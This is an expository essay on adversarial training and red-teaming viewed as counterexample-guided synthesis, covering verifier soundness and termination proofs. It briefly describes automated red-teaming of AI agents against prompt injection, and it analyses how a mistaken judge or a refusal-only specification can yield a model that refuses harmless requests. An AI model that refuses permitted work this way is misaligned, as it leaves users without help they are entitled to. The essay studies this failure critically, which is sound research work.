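# Adversarial training as counterexample-guided synthesis: when the loop terminates and what that proves

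## Adversarial training and counterexample-guided synthesis as one loop

In adversarial training, researchers or an automated attack search for inputs on which a machine-learning model fails. Developers train the model on those inputs to make it more reliable, and the search starts again on the new version. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) generates programs automatically. One algorithm proposes a program, a second looks for an input on which it fails, and the first uses that input to propose a better program. Adversarial training developed in neural-network research in the 2010s, and CEGIS came from programming-language research in the 2000s, with roots in the learning theory of the 1980s.

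Adversarial training and counterexample-guided synthesis are the same loop. A *learner* proposes a *candidate*, which is a model or a program. A *verifier* (theorists often say "oracle") either accepts the candidate or returns a *counterexample*, which is an allowed input on which the candidate violates the *specification*, the condition it must meet on every allowed input. One proposal and one answer make a *round*, and the *hypothesis space* is the set of all candidates the learner can propose. People who train neural networks rarely use these terms, but they are useful because synthesis researchers have used them to prove theorems about when such a loop stops.

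### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make image classifiers fail by changing a picture so slightly that a person would hardly notice. They used optimisation to search for the smallest change that would make the network give a wrong label of their choosing. In one set of altered pictures, the network labelled every one "ostrich". They named such inputs adversarial examples, and produced one for every sample they tried on every network they studied. Random noise did far less damage. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a classifier was still right about half the time when noise made the images barely readable, but it misclassified every adversarial example. Sampling can easily miss failures of this kind, even though a directed search finds them easily.

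The same paper contains an early form of adversarial training. Szegedy and colleagues mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the ordinary training data and kept replacing a random part of the pool with new ones. They aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary images, and a small network's test error fell below 1.2%, against about 1.3% with the best conventional technique they compared. But producing each adversarial example required an optimisation that took a lot of computation.

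Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made the search cheap. Their fast gradient sign method works out, for each pixel, which direction of change makes the network's error worse, and then moves every pixel by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in its bad direction:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

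Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $L$ the loss, a number that is high when the network's answer is bad. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and perturbed images equal weight in training, and kept generating new perturbed images against the current network. On MNIST, the error rate on perturbed images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence in its remaining wrong answers was 81.4%.

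What is this procedure trying to achieve? Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal down as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

For a given image $x$, an adversary chooses a perturbation $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta$ to maximize the loss. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages these worst-case losses over the data distribution $D$. Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimize that average. The set $\Delta$ is the *threat model*, a precise statement of what the attacker may do. For images, it usually allows every pixel to change by at most $\varepsilon$.

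If training drove this quantity to zero, no allowed perturbation would fool the network on the data the average covers. In practice, neither half of the problem is solved exactly. For the inner half, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small fast-gradient steps and moves back into $\Delta$ whenever a step leaves it. They acknowledged that PGD could miss isolated perturbations far worse than those it finds, although they found none in 100,000 random restarts on each of a handful of images. For the outer half, their best MNIST network classified slightly over 89% of images correctly against the strongest attacks they tried, and their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, classified 46% correctly. Training on PGD examples nevertheless became the leading defence against gradient-based attacks, according to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents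 as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026).

With language models, the search is called red-teaming. People or programs try to draw forbidden behaviour out of a model, and the developers patch what they find, often by further training. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes automated red-teaming of a browser agent to find and patch exploits before criminals use them. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained specifically to attack its other models, so that the company could fix their weaknesses before wider deployment. The attacker can use more or less any text, rather than only inputs within a small ball of radius $\varepsilon$, and the specification is a policy written in ordinary language.

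### Program synthesis from counterexamples

*Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau et al., 2006) introduced SKETCH, a programming language for people who know roughly how a fast program should look but not all its details. The programmer writes a sketch, which is a program with holes marked `??`, and a plain, slow reference program that defines the right answers. One example is finding the rightmost 0 in a string of bits. The reference program checks the bits one at a time. The sketch is a single line, `~(x + ??) & (x + ??)`, written by a programmer who remembers the trick but not the constants. The synthesizer fills in 0 and 1.

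Write $P(x)$ for the output of the reference program on input $x$, and $S(x,c)$ for the output of the sketch with the values $c$ in its holes. The task is then to decide whether

$$\exists c \;\; \forall x : \;\; P(x) = S(x, c)$$

and to find such a $c$. The difficulty lies in "for all $x$", since a 64-bit input already has $2^{64}$ possible values. Solar-Lezama and colleagues split the problem between two SAT solvers, which are programs that either find values making a logical formula true or prove that none exist. The first solver looks for a $c$ that makes the sketch agree with the reference program on a short list of stored inputs, at the start just one random input. If it finds none, nobody can complete the sketch. Otherwise the second solver looks for any input at all on which the completed sketch and the reference program disagree. If there is no such input, the program is correct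 and the loop ends. If there is one, it joins the list and the first solver tries again. The first solver is a *consistent learner*: each new candidate handles every stored counterexample correctly, so no rejected candidate ever comes back.

In the worst case the list grows to include every possible input, so the loop is guaranteed to end but may take too long to be useful. The method is practical because the list stays short. Synthesizing a program to reverse the bits of a 64-bit word took 59 rounds. The hardest case, one step of the AES encryption standard, had 32,768 unknown bits and took 655 rounds, with about 13 minutes spent proposing candidates and 66 checking them. By 2009 the method had its present name, and Solar-Lezama explained in *The Sketching Approach to Program Synthesis* that it works because a few well-chosen inputs are often enough to ensure that any candidate that handles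 them correctly handles every input correctly.

### Four rounds by hand

Division is slow on many processors, so compilers often replace division by a fixed number with a multiplication and a shift. Suppose a program has to compute $x/3$, rounded down, for every whole number $x$ from 0 to 15. The sketch multiplies $x$ by an unknown constant $c$, a whole number from 0 to 31, then divides by 32 using a shift, which drops the remainder.

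Suppose the learner always proposes the largest constant that handles every stored counterexample, and the verifier tries the inputs in order from 0 to 15 and returns the first one that fails.

| Round | Proposed $c$ | Verifier's answer | Constants that pass every stored counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | fails at $x=2$: 62/32 gives 1, should be 0 | 0 to 15 |
| 2 | 15 | fails at $x=5$: 75/32 gives 2, should be 1 | 7 to 12 |
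| 3 | 12 | fails at $x=8$: 96/32 gives 3, should be 2 | 8 to 11 |
| 4 | 11 | no failure on any of the 16 inputs; accepts | |

The learner reached the right constant, 11, after three counterexamples, but 8, 9 and 10 also pass all three. Those constants are wrong because each gives 0 for $x=3$. The learner reached 11 first because it picks the largest constant that passes. The reason to believe 11 is correct is the final check of all sixteen inputs.

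If the verifier is replaced by a tester who tries only the inputs 0 to 7, rounds 1 and 2 go exactly as before. In round 3 the constant 12 passes, because its first failure is at 8. The loop then stops with a program that is wrong on 8, 11 and 14, and the mistake would not appear anywhere in the record of the run.

### The older relative: equivalence queries

The theory of such exchanges predates program sketching. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) studied a learner that tries to identify an unknown set by asking a teacher questions. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a set. The teacher answers yes if it is the right one, and otherwise returns an element that is in one set but not the other. In Angluin's poker example, the unknown set contains every pair of hands in which the first beats the second, and the learner guesses "all pairs in which the first hand has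 two or three cards of equal value". The teacher can refute this guess with a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, which fits the learner's description even though the first hand loses.

Angluin required the learner to succeed whichever counterexample it receives, which makes it possible to count the queries a problem needs in the worst case. Because a human expert may be unable to answer equivalence queries reliably, she suggested testing the proposal on random examples instead and accepting it if none is a counterexample. This gives a weaker guarantee that, with high probability, the final answer is wrong on only a small share of inputs from the same distribution. An attacker does not draw inputs from that distribution, so the guarantee is of limited use in security.

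*Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) connects Angluin's model to the way companies update language models. A company deploys a language model, users flag bad responses, and the company updates the model and redeploys it. As in an equivalence query, the feedback depends on the model currently in use, whereas ordinary training uses a fixed dataset. In the paper's version, the environment may also accept a model that is merely good enough.

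Unlike in Angluin's setting, a synthesis problem usually has many acceptable answers, and the teacher knows only the properties an answer must have (Löding, Madhusudan and Neider, 2015). The same is true of training neural networks. *Abstract Learning Frameworks for Synthesis*, which describes this difference, calls a specification *realizable* if at least one candidate in the hypothesis space satisfies it. In the sixteen-input example, exactly one does. For a neural network of a given size, nobody may know whether any setting of the weights satisfies the specification. Mądry and colleagues found that resisting strong attacks takes a much larger network than classifying clean images does, so a network that classifies clean images well may still be too small to be robust.

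### Where the two loops match

| Role | Counterexample-guided synthesis | Adversarial training and red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis space | all ways to fill the holes in the sketch | all settings of the network's weights |
| Specification | agreement with the reference program on every input | acceptable behaviour on every input the threat model allows |
| Learner | a SAT solver | gradient descent |
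| Verifier | a second SAT solver, which covers all inputs | an attacker: PGD, a human red team, an attacking model |
| Counterexamples | a list that only grows | adversarial examples in the training data, often replaced by newer ones |
| Acceptance | a proof that no counterexample exists | a clean red-team report |

The most serious mismatch is in the last row, but two looser fits higher in the table also matter. One concerns memory. CEGIS keeps every counterexample and requires the next candidate to get all of them right. Goodfellow and colleagues trained against examples made for the current network, and gradient descent only lowers the average loss, so it isn't guaranteed to fix any particular example. A network can therefore fail again on an input that it failed on many rounds ago.

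The specification itself also changes character. The min-max objective is an average over images of the worst loss for each, and an average can be low while some images remain easy to attack. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, state the task in a way that is closer to CEGIS:

$$\min_{\theta}\; J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f\big(\text{net}_\theta(x)\big) \ge 0 \;\; \text{for all } x \in X$$

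The function $f$ is non-negative exactly when the network's output is acceptable, $X$ is the set of allowed inputs, and $J$ measures how badly the network performs its ordinary task. Safety is now a constraint on every input, so many successes can't make up for one failure. Each round replaces "all $x \in X$" with the finite list of counterexamples found so far, solves the resulting easier problem, and searches $X$ for a new violation.

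### Sound, complete, exact

A verifier is *sound* if it accepts only correct candidates, and *complete* if it accepts all of them. An *exact* verifier is both, and it returns a real counterexample whenever it rejects a candidate. Trying all sixteen inputs, as above, is exact. A *falsifier* is a search that returns only real counterexamples but can miss some. The tester who stopped at 7 was a falsifier, and so are the fast gradient sign method and PGD.

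A verifier can also be sound without being complete. For the constant 11, the product divided by 32 exceeds $x/3$ by $x/96$. An excess of at least zero and less than one third never changes the result after rounding down. A verifier that required an excess below one tenth would never accept a wrong constant, but it would also reject 11, whose excess at $x=15$ is about 0.16. Since no other constant is correct, the loop would have nothing left to accept. Neural-network verifiers that use loose bounds to save time can fail in the same way.

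The meanings of these terms vary between papers. Boetius and colleagues apply soundness and completeness to the search for counterexamples, and call a search complete if it finds a counterexample whenever one exists. PGD is sound but incomplete by their definitions, though it is complete but not sound by the definitions above. What they call a verifier is an exact verifier here. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, call an oracle sound if it answers every query correctly, which for the question "is this candidate right?" again means that it is exact.

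### What others have made of the parallel

Jha and Seshia compared synthesis with machine learning mainly to distinguish them. A synthesis algorithm searches for a candidate that meets a formal specification exactly, while a machine learning algorithm tolerates some error and usually has no formal specification. Synthesis designers also build the oracle as part of the solution, whereas machine learning practitioners use whatever source of examples they have. This second contrast fits adversarial training badly, because its developers choose and build the attacker. A company that trains a model solely to attack its other models is designing an oracle much as a synthesis researcher would.

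Boetius and colleagues treat adversarial training and counterexample-guided synthesis as one family of methods. They list Goodfellow's training method among the ways of removing counterexamples from a network, and they count adversarial attacks as falsifiers. They warn that the termination argument from program synthesis does not transfer to their setting, because it relies on a finite set of inputs and the input set there is infinite. For ordinary neural networks with bounded inputs, they could neither prove nor disprove that the loop ends.

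A CEGIS loop can end in a proof even when the candidate is a neural network. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) describes a loop that trains a neural controller together with a second network meant to certify that the controller behaves safely. An exact verifier checks both networks, and training continues on points near each counterexample. If the verifier finds no more counterexamples, the result is a proof that the controller behaves safely. A red team runs a similar loop with a falsifier instead of a verifier, so running out of successful attacks does not prove that none exist.

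Whether such a loop stops and what its stopping proves are separate questions. The tester who tried only eight inputs stopped a round early, with a wrong program. A loop with an exact verifier can keep finding genuine counterexamples forever and never produce a candidate that anyone has reason to trust.

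## What it means for the loop to terminate, and what a guarantee assumes

Researchers say that a loop has terminated, or converged, when any of four things happens: the budget of rounds runs out, a falsifier looks for a counterexample and finds none, the candidates stop changing (although nobody can tell that they have), or a sound verifier accepts. Only the last proves that the candidate meets the specification, and the word "converged" doesn't show whether it happened. Researchers use the word for runs of two 2026 systems that have a language model as the learner, but for one system it means that a model checker accepted, and for the other that a large set of tests passed.

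### Running out of rounds and running out of tests

*CONVER* (Pirzada, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the same name for proving assertions about C programs. Checking a large program all at once takes too long, so a language model writes a contract for each function, stating what the function requires when it is called and what it guarantees when it returns. A model checker, which searches a program's possible executions for a violation, then checks whether the assertion follows if every function satisfies its contract, and whether each function's code does satisfy it. When a check fails, the language model receives the counterexample and revises the contracts, for up to five rounds. A second stage allows up to five more rounds and also gives the model all the examples collected so far. If the checks still fail, ConVer reports that verification is inconclusive.

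When the loop reaches its round limit, the assertion may be false, or it may be true and the language model has not yet found contracts that prove it. The pseudocode from Pirzada and colleagues labels this exit "Falsified", which overstates the result, because the run has refuted at most the last set of contracts. Across the configurations they tried, four or five programs got stuck with contracts that were good enough to prove the assertion but too strong for some function to satisfy, and they suggest more rounds as one remedy. The limit hardly matters on easy programs. With the best of three language models, 43 of 45 short C programs passed both checks, 40 of them in a single round.

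*Self-evolving network verifiers* (Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever, 2026) uses a coding agent to extend a program that predicts how a computer network will route traffic. No document describes exactly what routers do, so the specification is the behaviour of the router software. A simulated or emulated network gives the right answer for one configuration under one set of conditions, such as a failed link, and every disagreement with the program's prediction is a counterexample. After the agent repairs the program, all the stored tests run again.

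A second agent reads the repaired code and invents situations that the code may get wrong. The loop ends only when every test passes and this agent has nothing to add. In one run, the program at first failed 100 of 316 tests. After the coding agent had repaired those failures, the second agent expanded the set to 544 tests, and three of the seven rounds turned up new failures. Five of the six runs had at least one round that turned up new failures. Protogeros and colleagues call a full pass on the stored tests "a fixed point of repair, not of correctness". They also acknowledge that when the second agent has nothing to add, nobody knows how close the code is to having no counterexamples left.

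Jha and Seshia's formal model distinguishes between failing to find a counterexample and establishing that none exists. A *counterexample query* requests a counterexample from the oracle, which may answer "none" only because its search failed. A *correctness query* checks whether the candidate is correct, and the oracle must return a counterexample if it is not. Jha and Seshia model standard CEGIS with the weaker counterexample query because some working synthesizers rely on a verifier that can find errors but cannot establish that there are none. A system called CEGIS may therefore terminate because its candidate was proved correct or only because the verifier found no counterexample.

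### Right without knowing it

The idea that a learner can settle on the right answer without being able to know that it has done so comes from E. Mark Gold's work on language learning in the 1960s. Gold's learner receives information about an unknown language one piece at a time and guesses the language after each piece. This process never ends. In the abstract of his 1967 paper, reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, a class of languages is learnable if, for every language in the class, the guesses are all the same and correct after some finite time.

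A small example shows why this is weaker than it sounds. Someone picks a whole number $N$ and reads out numbers from 0 to $N$ in any order, with repetitions, so that each of them comes up eventually. The learner always guesses that $N$ is the largest number it has heard so far. Once $N$ has come up, the guess is right and never changes again. But if the largest number so far is 17, the learner can't rule out a later 18, however long it waits. So neither the learner nor anyone watching can ever tell that the guess is final.

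Jha and Seshia use the same standard for synthesis. A procedure solves a problem if, from some round on, its candidate is correct and stays the same. A red team that would eventually find every failure, working with a developer who fixes each one for good, could meet this standard. The current model might already be the final one, but no one would ever be able to confirm that.

### Why acceptance proves correctness

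Write $\Phi$ for the set of candidates that meet the specification. Soundness means that, for every candidate $h$,

$$\text{the verifier accepts } h \;\Rightarrow\; h \in \Phi .$$

If the loop returns only candidates that the verifier has accepted, it follows immediately that every candidate it returns is in $\Phi$.

The correctness of an accepted candidate does not depend on the learner, which can be a SAT solver, gradient descent, a language model, a random generator, or a program written by an enemy. This is why ConVer can let a language model write the contracts, even though the model often gets them wrong. As Pirzada and colleagues point out, the soundness of the result depends only on the model checker.

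The guarantee then depends entirely on the verifier, and real verifiers leave some things unchecked. The model checker in ConVer cannot handle the parts of a contract that list what a function may change through a pointer, so the tool removes them, and whether the function leaves other memory alone goes unchecked. The basic method also covers loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions, unless someone supplies an invariant, a condition that each repetition preserves.

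The theorem does not guarantee that the verifier will ever accept a candidate. It holds for a learner that proposes the same wrong candidate in every round, because the loop never returns anything. It also holds for any learner paired with a verifier that rejects everything, since such a verifier is trivially sound.

### What has to hold for the loop to stop

A guarantee that the loop stops needs several more premises. Löding and colleagues define most of them exactly, including the two conditions on the verifier that they call progress and honesty.

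- The specification stays fixed. A stored counterexample records a demand, and a demand from last year's specification may forbid what this year's requires. The network project is exposed to this, because router behaviour can shift even between minor software releases, and a stored answer may then be out of date.
- The specification is realizable.
- The learner is consistent, at least for as long as some candidate fits all the stored counterexamples.
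- The verifier makes progress. It accepts a correct candidate, and its answer to a wrong one rules out at least that candidate.
- The verifier is honest. None of its answers rules out a correct candidate.
- The hypothesis space has a suitable shape, for instance because it is finite.

Honesty can fail even if every reported failure is real. Suppose a question has several good answers, a model gives a bad one, and the developer stores one of the good answers as the required one. The model did fail, but the stored example rules out every candidate that would give a different good answer.

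Even without the premise about the hypothesis space, the other premises ensure that the learner never proposes the same candidate twice. The verifier is honest, so every correct candidate continues to fit the stored examples. The specification is realizable, so at least one correct candidate exists, and a consistent learner can always propose a candidate that fits. The verifier makes progress, so a rejected candidate no longer fits and the learner won't propose it again. If there are $n$ candidates, the learner therefore reaches a correct one by round $n$.

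If there are infinitely many candidates, never repeating one is not enough to guarantee that the loop terminates. Löding and colleagues prove only that it converges in the limit, in a stronger sense than Gold's, because their sequence of rounds can continue past all the whole numbers. After rounds 1, 2, 3 and so on comes a further round in which the learner has every counterexample from the infinitely many rounds before it, and more rounds can follow. A sequence without repetitions that is long enough in this sense must exhaust any hypothesis space, so it must include a correct candidate. Gold's learner is right after finitely many rounds, but nothing confirms that it is correct. Here the verifier would confirm a correct candidate immediately, but the loop may need infinitely many rounds to reach one, which no real loop can run.

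This can happen in very simple cases. Suppose each candidate is a filter that blocks every whole number from $k$ upwards, for some $k = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$, and one extra candidate blocks nothing. The specification forbids blocking any number, so only the extra candidate meets it. A learner that always proposes the smallest $k$ that fits the stored counterexamples starts with $k = 0$. The verifier returns a number that the filter wrongly blocks, say 0, and the learner moves to $k = 1$, then 2, and so on. If the verifier returns a million instead, the learner moves to a million and one.

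The loop never stops, even though the specification is fixed and realizable, the learner is consistent, and the verifier is honest and makes progress. The filter that blocks nothing fits the counterexamples in every round, but the learner always prefers some $k$ that also fits them. A learner that started with the filter that blocks nothing would finish in one round. Guarantees of finite termination come from restrictions that prevent this, such as a finite hypothesis space or an order in which the learner must try the candidates.

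### A judge that flags good behaviour

When the specification is a policy in ordinary language, a person or another model has to judge whether an answer violates it, and judges make mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags good behaviour is a dishonest verifier in the sense of Löding and colleagues, and one such mistake can make the loop fail.

Suppose there are five candidate models and four requests. The specification requires a model to answer the first two requests and refuse the last two, and only model C does this.

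| Candidate | Treating a burn | Killing a frozen computer process | Making a nerve agent | Writing a phishing email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | answers | answers | answers | answers |
| B | answers | answers | answers | refuses |
| C | answers | answers | refuses | refuses |
| D | answers | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| E | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses |

The learner proposes the first candidate in alphabetical order that fits all the stored examples. With an honest verifier, it proposes A, learns that it must refuse the nerve agent request, skips B, and proposes C, which the verifier accepts.

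Now suppose that the judge wrongly flags A's answer about the frozen process because of the word "killing". The stored example requires a refusal, which eliminates A, B and C, so the learner proposes D. If the judge makes the same mistake every time, it accepts D, and the loop ends with a model that refuses a harmless request. If the mistake was a one-off, the judge rejects D for refusing that request. The stored examples then require both an answer and a refusal, no candidate fits, and the learner reports that the problem has no solution, even though C is one.

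The learner keeps every counterexample, which prevents it from repeating a candidate when the verifier is correct but makes the effect of a wrong counterexample permanent. Even a low error rate is therefore a problem over a long run. Suppose that a judge wrongly excludes the only correct candidate in 1% of rounds, independently each time. Over 59 rounds, as many as SKETCH needed to reverse the bits of a word, the correct candidate survives with probability $0.99^{59} \approx 0.55$. Over the 655 rounds of its AES problem, that probability is about 0.001. Errors have less effect on a learner that only lowers an average loss, because one wrong label among thousands changes the average very little. This is part of the reason for not requiring consistency with every label when the labels are noisy, but without that requirement we can no longer argue that rejected candidates never return.

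Something close to this happened in ConVer, which stores examples of failure for the language model to avoid. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a contract with a syntax error, the tool stored the parse error as if it were evidence about what the contract should mean. The model then avoided that surface pattern but kept producing other malformed contracts until the rounds ran out. Some other stored examples were empty because the tool could not read the model checker's output. These ruled out nothing, which is a failure of progress. Haiku succeeded on 37 of 45 programs with the stored examples and 39 without them. The difference is small, and Pirzada and colleagues ran each configuration only once. The other two language models, which made fewer syntax errors, gained one and two programs from the stored examples.

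### A specification that refusal satisfies

If the table left out the two harmless requests, the specification would cover only what a model must refuse, and C, D and E would all meet it. A sound verifier would then accept E, which refuses everything, and the proof of correctness would hold for E as well as for C.

A specification that only lists forbidden outputs is always realizable if some candidate refuses every request. A learner that proposes this candidate first will stop after one round with a proof that it meets the specification. This is the easiest way to guarantee termination, but the guarantee is of very little use to anyone who wants to use the model. The usual remedy is to include usefulness as a constraint or as a quantity to optimise. Developers of language models discourage blanket refusal by also training on harmless requests.

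ConVer has a guard of this kind. Every function satisfies a contract that promises nothing, but such contracts are too weak to prove an assertion that depends on what the functions do. ConVer therefore has the language model weaken its contracts when the function check fails and strengthen them when the whole-program check fails. A red team that reports only harmful answers has no such opposing check, so it doesn't catch a model that refuses harmless requests.

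### Perturbations that change the right answer

For image classifiers, the usual specification is that the label must stay the same whenever an image changes by at most $\varepsilon$. This assumes that no change of that size alters what the image shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found that this assumption fails for the handwritten digits of MNIST.

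The researchers tried to turn one digit into another by changing each pixel by at most 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. For 100 digits, a program moved the image towards the closest digit of a different class, and one of the researchers edited 50 more by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. For 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the handmade ones, at least 70% of people agreed on a new digit.

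Tramèr and colleagues showed these images to a classifier with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of the MNIST test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could move it from the correct original label. Consistent with the proof, the classifier gave the original label to 96% of the automatic examples. But it agreed with people on only 63% of them, and on 12% of the handmade ones. The verifier was sound, but the specification required the classifier to keep the original label even when the change had made that label wrong.

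Adding a requirement that the classifier label every digit as people do doesn't fix this, because it makes the specification contradictory. If a permitted change turns a 3 into a 5, the original clause requires the label 3 for the altered image and the new clause requires 5. No network of any size can satisfy both, so more rounds of training won't help.

In adversarial training, the attack causes this harm by supplying counterexamples with the wrong label. If a classifier correctly calls the altered image a 5, the attack returns the image as a counterexample with its original label, 3, and training then teaches the classifier to answer 3. Measurements by Tramèr and colleagues fit this account. They tested networks on images that had been changed by a distance of at most 0.3 and that people now labelled differently. An undefended network agreed with people on 33% of these images, while the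 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against changes within that same distance never agreed with them. Agreement fell as networks were trained against larger changes, and even models robust only to changes below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended one.

Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the conflict, because MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and the ambiguous images hardly occur among them. A better measure of distance isn't a simple fix either. Tramèr and colleagues prove that it is as hard to construct a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes as it is to construct a perfect classifier. Anyone who had such a distance could classify a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. Shrinking $\varepsilon$ removes some contradictions, but it also excludes larger changes that people would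 never notice.

### Specifications that no candidate meets

A loop can end usefully even when the specification is unrealizable, because the learner can report that there is no solution once no candidate fits the stored counterexamples, as in SKETCH. *Proving Unrealizability for Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Hu, Breck and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the program must return the larger of two numbers $x$ and $y$, but may only add together copies of $x$, $y$, 0 and 1. Every such program computes $ax + by + c$ for some whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$. The input (0,0) forces $c=0$, (1,0) forces $a=1$, and (0,1) forces $b=1$. On (1,1) the program must therefore return 2, but the right answer is 1, so these four inputs rule out all of the infinitely many possible programs.

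Hu and colleagues also construct a problem on which the loop runs forever. The program must return its input $x$, but it may only compare $x$ with constants and return constants. The learner might begin with a program that always returns 0. That fails on 1, so the next program returns 1 if $x$ is 1, and 0 otherwise. That program fails on 2, so the learner adds another branch, and so on.

Each of these programs can return only finitely many different values, so all of them are wrong. But for any finite list of counterexamples, some program has enough branches to handle them all. The learner is consistent and the verifier is exact. The verifier also counts as honest, because there is no correct candidate for it to exclude. Every round permanently fixes a real failure, but infinitely many remain. The loop can therefore produce a long record of successful patches even when no candidate can meet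 the specification.

Someone watching the loop can't tell from the record of rounds alone that no solution exists. The learner with the number filters also fixed one failure after another without end, even though a solution existed in that case. For the general class of synthesis problems that Hu and colleagues study, no algorithm can always decide whether a solution exists.

Partial methods can prove some problems unrealizable. Hu, Breck and colleagues built a tool that did so for 59 of 132 unrealizable test problems, using between one and nine counterexamples each. Existing synthesizers could not do this for any of them. Hu, D'Antoni and colleagues raised the number to 70 in *Exact and Approximate Methods for Proving Unrealizability of Syntax-Guided Synthesis Problems* (2020) by calculating which outputs the permitted programs can produce on the stored inputs. For example, if every permitted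 program computes a multiple of $3x$, its output at $x=1$ must be a multiple of 3. A specification that asks for $2x+2$ requires 4 there, so this one input proves the problem unrealizable.

The method of Hu and colleagues always determines whether some permitted program fits a given finite list of examples when programs are built from whole-number addition and if-then-else branches. On the problem of returning $x$ unchanged, each finite list has a permitted program that fits it, so the loop continues.

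## Restrictions on the candidates that force the loop to stop

Suppose the candidates are the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, only 7 meets the specification, and the verifier responds to each wrong proposal by ruling out only that number. A learner that proposes 8, 9, 10 and so on is always consistent with the verifier's answers but never reaches 7. A learner that starts at 0 and counts up succeeds on its eighth proposal. The two learners have the same specification and verifier, and differ only in the order in which they try the candidates.

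Löding and colleagues describe three ways to ensure that a loop stops after finitely many rounds. The designer can allow only finitely many candidates, have the learner always propose the simplest candidate that fits, or find an ordering in which the learner can safely start with the largest candidate. All three need a realizable specification, a consistent learner, and a verifier whose counterexamples always rule out the candidate just proposed and never rule out a correct one.

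### Finitely many candidates

As the previous section showed, a consistent learner needs at most as many rounds as there are candidates. If the only candidates are the numbers from 0 to 15, even the learner that starts at 8 must pick a number from 0 to 7 once the verifier has rejected 8 to 15.

The synthesis loop must stop if the candidates have only finitely many different behaviours. Infinitely many programs answer yes or no for each number from 0 to 15, but they produce only $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ patterns of answers. A counterexample to one program also rules out every other program with the same pattern. SKETCH stops for the simpler reason that its holes have finitely many possible fillings. Löding and colleagues also cite Houdini, a tool that combines statements from a fixed list to find a condition that holds throughout a program's loop. A list of 20 statements gives about a million combinations.

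### The simplest candidate first

If there are infinitely many candidates, the learner needs to rank them so that any two can be compared, with ties allowed, and only finitely many rank at or below any given one. Ranking programs by length works because a finite alphabet gives only finitely many programs of each length. Löding and colleagues use the term *Occam learner* for a learner that always proposes a lowest-ranked candidate among those that fit the data so far. The name comes from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations.

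Let $T$ be any correct candidate. The verifier returns only genuine counterexamples, so $T$ fits the stored ones in every round. An Occam learner therefore never proposes a candidate that ranks above $T$, since $T$ would be a simpler choice. Only finitely many candidates do not rank above $T$, and the learner never repeats one, so it must reach a correct candidate and stop. That candidate is also among the simplest correct ones.

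The proof uses the simplicity ordering only to ensure that finitely many candidates come before $T$. The number filters in the previous section did not meet this condition because the learner ranked the one correct filter behind infinitely many wrong ones. If that filter were ranked hundredth, the loop would stop within 100 rounds.

The guarantee sets no limit on the number of proposals, because nobody knows in advance where the first correct candidate ranks. If the target is 1,000,000 instead of 7, the learner that counts up from 0 needs 1,000,001 proposals.

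### The largest candidate first

A finite set of candidates or an Occam learner guarantees termination even if the verifier only answers yes or no, but the third method depends on the counterexamples. Löding and colleagues knew of no synthesis algorithm that used this method, so they built one for intervals of integers, which may be unbounded in either direction.

Their learner first proposes the empty interval. If that is wrong, the verifier has to return a number that belongs in the target. From then on, the learner proposes the largest interval that contains every number known to belong and none known not to. If the target runs from 3 to 9, a run might look like this:

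| Round | Proposed interval | Verifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | 7 belongs |
| 2 | all whole numbers | 1,000 does not belong |
| 3 | everything up to 999 | −50 does not belong |
| 4 | −49 to 999 | 12 does not belong |
| 5 | −49 to 11 | 10 does not belong |
| 6 | −49 to 9 | 2 does not belong |
| 7 | 3 to 9 | accepts |

The verifier can make the run long by choosing distant numbers in rounds 2 and 3, so the number of rounds can't be bounded in advance. But by round 4 the proposal contains only 1,042 wrong numbers, and every later counterexample removes at least one of them.

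The general proof relies on a *well-quasi-ordering*, an ordering in which every infinite sequence has some member that is at least as large as an earlier one. Suppose the loop ran forever. Some proposal would then be at least as large as an earlier one, and for intervals strictly larger, because the learner never repeats a proposal. The later proposal fits all the counterexamples so far, including those the learner had when it made the earlier proposal. So the earlier proposal was not the largest that fit, which contradicts the learner's rule.

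The first round matters because intervals in general can shrink without end, as in "everything up to 0", "everything up to −1", "everything up to −2" and so on. Intervals that all contain 7 cannot shrink forever, since their ends can only move in as far as 7. The method would also fail if the verifier reported only that the proposed interval was wrong. After it rejected "all whole numbers", there would be no largest interval left to propose, because "everything up to $n$" grows with $n$. Löding and colleagues extend the algorithm to boxes in any number of dimensions, which can represent limits on several quantities at once.

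### How few examples can be enough

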